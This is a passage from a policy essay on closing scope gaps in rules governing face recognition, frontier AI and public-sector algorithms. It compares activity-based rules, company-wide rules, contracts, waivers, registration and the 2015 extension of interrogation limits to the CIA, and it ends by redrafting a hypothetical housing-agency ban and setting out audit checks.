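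How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. One traced search is enough to open an investigation into a breach in Austin. The claim that local bans are pointless because police just turn to neighbouring departments requires a leakage rate, and nobody has the counts to calculate one.

"No" in the table means there is no public record of activity moving, though it may still have moved. Grok's users, for example, may well have switched to the website in large numbers. The company incidents are different because both companies would probably have run those tests anyway.

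### Secrecy and the missing counts

Counts are best for public forums and search engines, where the activity is easy to see, and worst for intelligence agencies, military systems and unreleased models, where a mistake could do more harm. Secrecy usually hides the activity outside the rule, which is the numerator of the fraction. Classified budgets hid it in this way after Total Information Awareness.

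Secrecy also distorts the list of known cases, because some requests leave no record. According to Biometric Update, Boudin, the former San Francisco district attorney, said of face recognition, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." If he is right, a city with no recorded requests may have officers who made none or officers who kept their requests off the record.

Confidential information can still be used to produce a public estimate. British banks' capital requirements were secret, but Aiyar and colleagues studied them using the databases of the Bank of England and the financial regulator, and published results without revealing any bank's requirement. An inspector general with the right clearances could do the same with classified logs and publish only a range for the leakage rate.

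Such an estimate depends on records that someone designed for the purpose:

- **A baseline.** Logging should begin well before the rule takes effect, ideally a year before its announcement. Nobody can recreate a missing baseline later.
- **Uses as well as tools.** An inventory that lists each tool once looks the same whether an agency uses it ten times a year or ten thousand.
- **The requester as well as the operator.** If Leander logs a search only under its own officer's name, Austin's part in it disappears.
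- **A shared identifier.** A case number lets an auditor match records from two agencies. A digital fingerprint of the photo can do so without either agency sharing the image, though it may fail if someone has cropped the photo.
- **Refusals.** A request that one unit refuses and another fulfils the next day is strong evidence of movement.

An AI company would need to record how much computing power each unreleased model uses for its own work, when the model was ready for release, and why the company held it back. The company should write down its reasons when it makes the decision, because an explanation written after a regulator asks is easy to tailor. When a customer changes supplier, it should record which tasks the old model refused and whether the new one performed them.

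These logs carry risks too. A log of every face search identifies suspects, many of them innocent, and a log of military uses would interest foreign intelligence services. The detailed entries should stay with the agency and its auditor, and only the totals need to be public.

If a rule is already in force and nobody recorded a baseline, the supplier's billing records are probably the best substitute. A supplier that charges by the search or by the amount of text processed has to count its customers' use, and its records may go back to before the rule.

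## Ways to close a gap and what they cost

Closing a scope gap puts new duties on someone, and the burden of those duties can outweigh the harm they prevent. A drafter should therefore first consider leaving the boundary where it is.

### When to leave a gap open

If a substitute rule gives comparable protection, a second rule mostly adds paperwork. The drafter should still name the substitute in the explanatory notes, because repealing it would turn the exclusion into a gap. President Trump rescinded one such substitute, the 2024 framework for AI in national security systems, in June 2026.

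Low leakage is a weaker reason not to extend a rule. In the invented example of a city ban that moved 40 face searches a year to a neighbouring force, extending the ban to that force would stop those 40, but also every search it runs for its own cases, which its residents may want. If only the displaced searches are a concern, limiting what the city's officers may receive would address them and let the neighbour's own searches continue. But if the neighbour's own searches are just as risky, they need a rule even if no searches have moved there from the city.

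Wider coverage can also burden research. The functional triggers that Kwon and Casper suggest, such as a company relying on a system's work, are well targeted but hard to verify. A mechanical trigger, such as a limit on the total computing power used to run a model, is easier to check, but it may catch heavy use that is harmless and miss light use that is dangerous.

Lawmakers sometimes lack the power to close a gap. A city, for example, cannot bind federal agents, so it can act only on its own staff, money and contracts. Ambitious coverage can also cause a bill to fail. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI failed while more modest ones became law. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

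### Covering an activity, whoever carries it out

An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) recommends such rules in finance when the activity itself is dangerous and a regulator can control it without looking at the rest of the firm. Making sexual deepfakes fits that description, because the victim suffers whether the image was made with a large company's product or on a hobbyist's computer.

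This remedy suits gaps between organisations that do the same work, but it fails if the rule still applies only to certain organisations. Borio and colleagues give the example of caps on lending relative to a property's value or the borrower's income. These are rules about lending, but in practice they may apply only to banks, so other lenders can take the business.

A definition can also be too wide. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a "decision" included small steps towards the final decision. On their reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media,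 because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. A court might have rejected that reading, but employers would have had to pay lawyers in the meantime.

An activity rule also needs an enforcer with power over everyone who does the activity. If one agency inspects police forces and another inspects shops, the same ban may be enforced strictly in one place and ignored in the other.

### Covering the whole company

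Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI mainly by company rather than by model or use. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what duties should follow, which could range from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

They argue that thresholds based on a model's training go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month of the S.B. 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding. It almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. Training computation is also hard to define, since a drafter must decide whether it includes failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

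A company-wide duty can cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as a spy stealing a training method or a company combining several small models into a dangerous system. The company reports at set intervals on dangerous new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, which avoids disputes about when a changing model becomes a new one. That would suit an internal model that improves slightly every day. Such a duty could also have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack, without anyone having to decide whether a test counts as "internal use".

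One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing on corporate structure but less so on bookkeeping. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out much of their work if the rules ignored repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model. A spending test raises similar questions, such as whether to count chips in the year a company buys them or over the years it uses them.

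The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime for firms behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

The approach also does little about a reseller or police force that runs someone else's model. It works best for gaps inside a company, such as internal use and affiliates, while activity rules work better for gaps between organisations. The two can be combined, as Borio and colleagues recommend for finance. The Bank for International Settlements' *Fintech regulation* (2021) also finds a strong case for more company-wide rules when large technology firms offer financial services. The US state laws on frontier AI already combine a test of the company with a test of the model. Basing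 the company test on spending instead of revenue would close their gap for developers that sell nothing.

### Barring results from others

If a lawmaker can't bind the organisation that runs a tool, it can forbid its own staff to use the results, as several US cities have done with face recognition. Such a ban also suits cases where one organisation shares a tool's results with another but not the software, such as when an intelligence office sends traveller scores to a border agency.

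The ban fails if nobody records where information came from. An officer may not know that a name in an email came from a face search, and one who does know can leave it out of the report. Requiring staff to ask for the source and write down the answer would prevent some honest mistakes, but it takes time with every outside tip.

### Passing duties down through contracts

A contract can extend a duty to a company that the rule doesn't cover. The tax agency in the earlier example could require its contractor, Cole, to keep logs, be able to halt the model, and put the same terms in any subcontract. Contracts work well for contractors and resellers because the customer can refuse to pay.

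Contract clauses work badly if the customer can't see what the supplier does, or if only one supplier can do the job. The duties normally end with the contract, and members of the public who suffer harm usually can't enforce them. Small suppliers may also have several customers who each want a different kind of log, so a standard clause can save a lot of work.

### Covering everything, with recorded waivers

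A rule can cover every unit by default and let an official grant written exceptions. It then covers units the drafter never thought of, such as an office that opens two years later. Each exception should name the unit, the duty, the reason, the person responsible and an end date, after which the duty automatically applies again.

The main weakness of waivers is that an official who has to sign 500 a year, rather than five, will probably approve them in batches instead of reading each one. If most units need a waiver from the same duty, the duty is probably badly designed, and changing the rule would be more honest than continuing to waive it.

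### Registration

Registration helps when officials don't know which units exist. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Officials must establish that the law covers a company before they can demand information from it, but they often need that information, such as a model's training computation, to establish coverage. A duty to register requires the company to come forward first.

If New York and Illinois added unreleased models to their registers of developers, officials could check the companies' summaries on internal use against the registers. The registers would need strong protection, because thieves and foreign spies could use them to find out which companies hold the most valuable models. Registration doesn't make a model safer, and a company willing to hide a model may leave it off the register.

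### A power to extend the law later

Lawmakers can pass a narrow rule now and let officials widen it later, as the UK has done for chatbots. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses pairing a broad definition in the statute with an agency's power to update a more detailed one. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the European Commission can already amend the AI Act's computing threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

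Officials should be able to narrow the rule as well. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass the US states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier.

A power can close a gap only if officials use it, so the statute should set them a deadline for a decision. Congress would also have to state the power plainly, because US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

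Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. The executive branch was considering one for AI in 2026, according to Lawfare. Lawfare's proposed design would legally bind all frontier developers. Such a body could probably change its rules faster than Congress could change the law. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would stifle development.

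### A parallel regime for secret units

A secret unit can have the same duties as other units but report to an inspector general and congressional committees instead of the public. This suits intelligence and military work where publicity would do harm but testing would not.

An oversight regime fails if its overseers lack technical staff or if one official can abolish it. A statute is harder to undo, and Congress has extended a military rule to the intelligence agencies before.

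### How Congress extended interrogation limits to the CIA

The US Congress passed the *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* amid controversy over the treatment of prisoners in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. One section limited interrogators to the techniques in the Army Field Manual, but only for prisoners in the Defense Department's custody. Another banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any part of the government. Garcia explains in *Interrogation of Detainees* (2009), a report for Congress, that the CIA was therefore bound by the general ban but not by the manual.

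The general ban proved a poor substitute for the manual because it left much more open to interpretation. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Justice Department had concluded in a secret opinion that the ban did not rule out techniques such as simulated drowning, at least for suspects with crucial information about a future attack. The manual's 2006 edition expressly forbids simulated drowning and authorises 19 other techniques.

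Congress voted in 2008 to bind the CIA to the manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009. Congress made it law in section 1045 of *Public Law 114–92* (2015), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016.

The president's support was probably the most important change, since both houses had already backed the idea in 2008. Agencies had also worked under the order for six years. The order set up a Special Task Force on Interrogation and Transfer Policies to study whether the manual suited agencies outside the military. The task force found that "no additional or different guidance was necessary for other agencies", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Army Field Manual and KSM* (2009). Its members included the CIA, and its conclusion was unanimous, according to the Center for Victims of Torture's *McCain Feinstein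 Amendment Factsheet* (2015).

In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), Senator Dianne Feinstein argued that the amendment would prohibit an already defunct programme, and quoted CIA director John Brennan's promise not to revive it. Senator John McCain read out a statement of support from David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director. The amendment passed 78 to 21.

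The drafting also made the rule easier for other agencies to adopt by letting them use their own "substantially equivalent" process where the manual requires a Pentagon official's approval. But Congress weakened other parts of the amendment between the version in the Congressional Record of 9 June 2015 and the final act.

| Term | Proposed in June 2015 | Enacted in November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | May keep using authorised techniques without force, threats or promises | Exempt from the section's interrogation limits |
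| First review of the manual | Within one year | No sooner than three years |
| Standard for revising the manual | Legal, without force or threats, and based on current evidence | Legal, and without force or threats |

The repair created a new boundary because the law enforcement exemption names the whole Department of Homeland Security, which includes an intelligence office. The general ban on cruel treatment still applies to the department. But Garcia noted that this ban did not appear to stop the government from handing a prisoner to another country that would use such treatment, although treaties and other laws might. An AI rule that depends on who runs the system has a similar weakness if an agency can send its data to an ally.

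Senator John Cornyn objected that a public manual lets enemies train to resist the techniques it describes. A published test for a military AI model could carry a similar risk, which a classified annex could reduce.

The 2024 AI framework had much less time to become normal practice, and Congress never made it law. Repeating the 2015 approach for AI would require a written standard that the military already follows. The minimum practices in M-25-21 are probably the best candidate, because the Pentagon must already apply them to its high-impact AI outside national security systems. A "substantially equivalent" clause could let intelligence agencies use cleared reviewers and secret records.

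### Redrafting a one-sentence ban

Suppose an imaginary Housing Agency decides who gets emergency housing. It uses a program called Plover, which predicts from bank and police records whether an applicant will be a difficult tenant. After Plover's scores lead the agency to turn away several families wrongly, the legislature passes a one-sentence ban:

> The Housing Agency shall not use Plover to assess applications for emergency housing.

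This leaves three gaps. The agency can buy a rival product that makes the same prediction, or pay a contractor to assess applications with Plover. A city council that runs Plover for its own housing can also email its scores to the agency. A revised text could close all three:

> 1. The Housing Agency must not use a predictive score to assess an application for emergency housing. A predictive score is any number, rank or label that software produces to predict a person's behaviour. It does not include a calculation of need under published rules.
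> 2. The Agency must require by contract that anyone who assesses applications on its behalf, including a subcontractor, follows this section and gives the Agency's inspectors access to the relevant records.
> 3. The Agency must not request a predictive score from anyone else or rely on one it receives. Staff who receive a score must log its source and date within two working days and keep it from whoever decides the application.

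| Clause | Gap it closes | New burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival products | Staff must check every program that sorts applicants and settle borderline cases, such as software that flags likely fraud |
| 2 | Contractors | The agency must renegotiate contracts and pay for inspections; small charities may stop bidding |
| 3 | Scores from other organisations | Staff must ask where outside information came from, and may have to disregard a correct warning |

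The last burden could be serious if the warning concerned a violent applicant. The legislature could allow a waiver for a specific threat to someone's safety, with written reasons and a copy to the inspector.

The new text still does not stop the council from using Plover on its own applicants. If the scores are equally unreliable for them, the legislature needs a rule covering all public housing, which would bind many more landlords.

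### Checks after the repair

An auditor should first redo the table of units, using the new text and current lists of contracts and user accounts. The council now needs its own row, marked "uncovered" for its own applicants. A contractor may also have hired a subcontractor since the last audit.

The next step is to test every access point. With the agency's permission, a tester could submit a fictional application through its website, its telephone line and each contractor's office, then read the complete files. The tester should also check that old staff accounts can no longer open Plover and that any automatic feed from the council has stopped.

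The log of outside scores won't show an entry that someone left out, so the auditor should also pick closed case files at random, look for scores or unexplained refusals, and check whether the log has matching entries. If 5 per cent of files contain an unlogged score, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the rate is 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 300 files for the same chance. A clean sample of 60 therefore suggests that the rate is below 5 per cent, but it can't show that the practice has stopped.

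The rule should also set a review date and name the person responsible. Section 1045's three-year interval would be slow for AI. A first review after one year would be better, or sooner if the agency changes contractor or a supplier adds a prediction feature. The reviewer should count waivers, staff hours and delayed applications as well as forbidden scores. If clause 3 has taken thousands of staff hours, the samples contain no forbidden scores and nobody has tried to send one, the legislature could reasonably narrow the clause.
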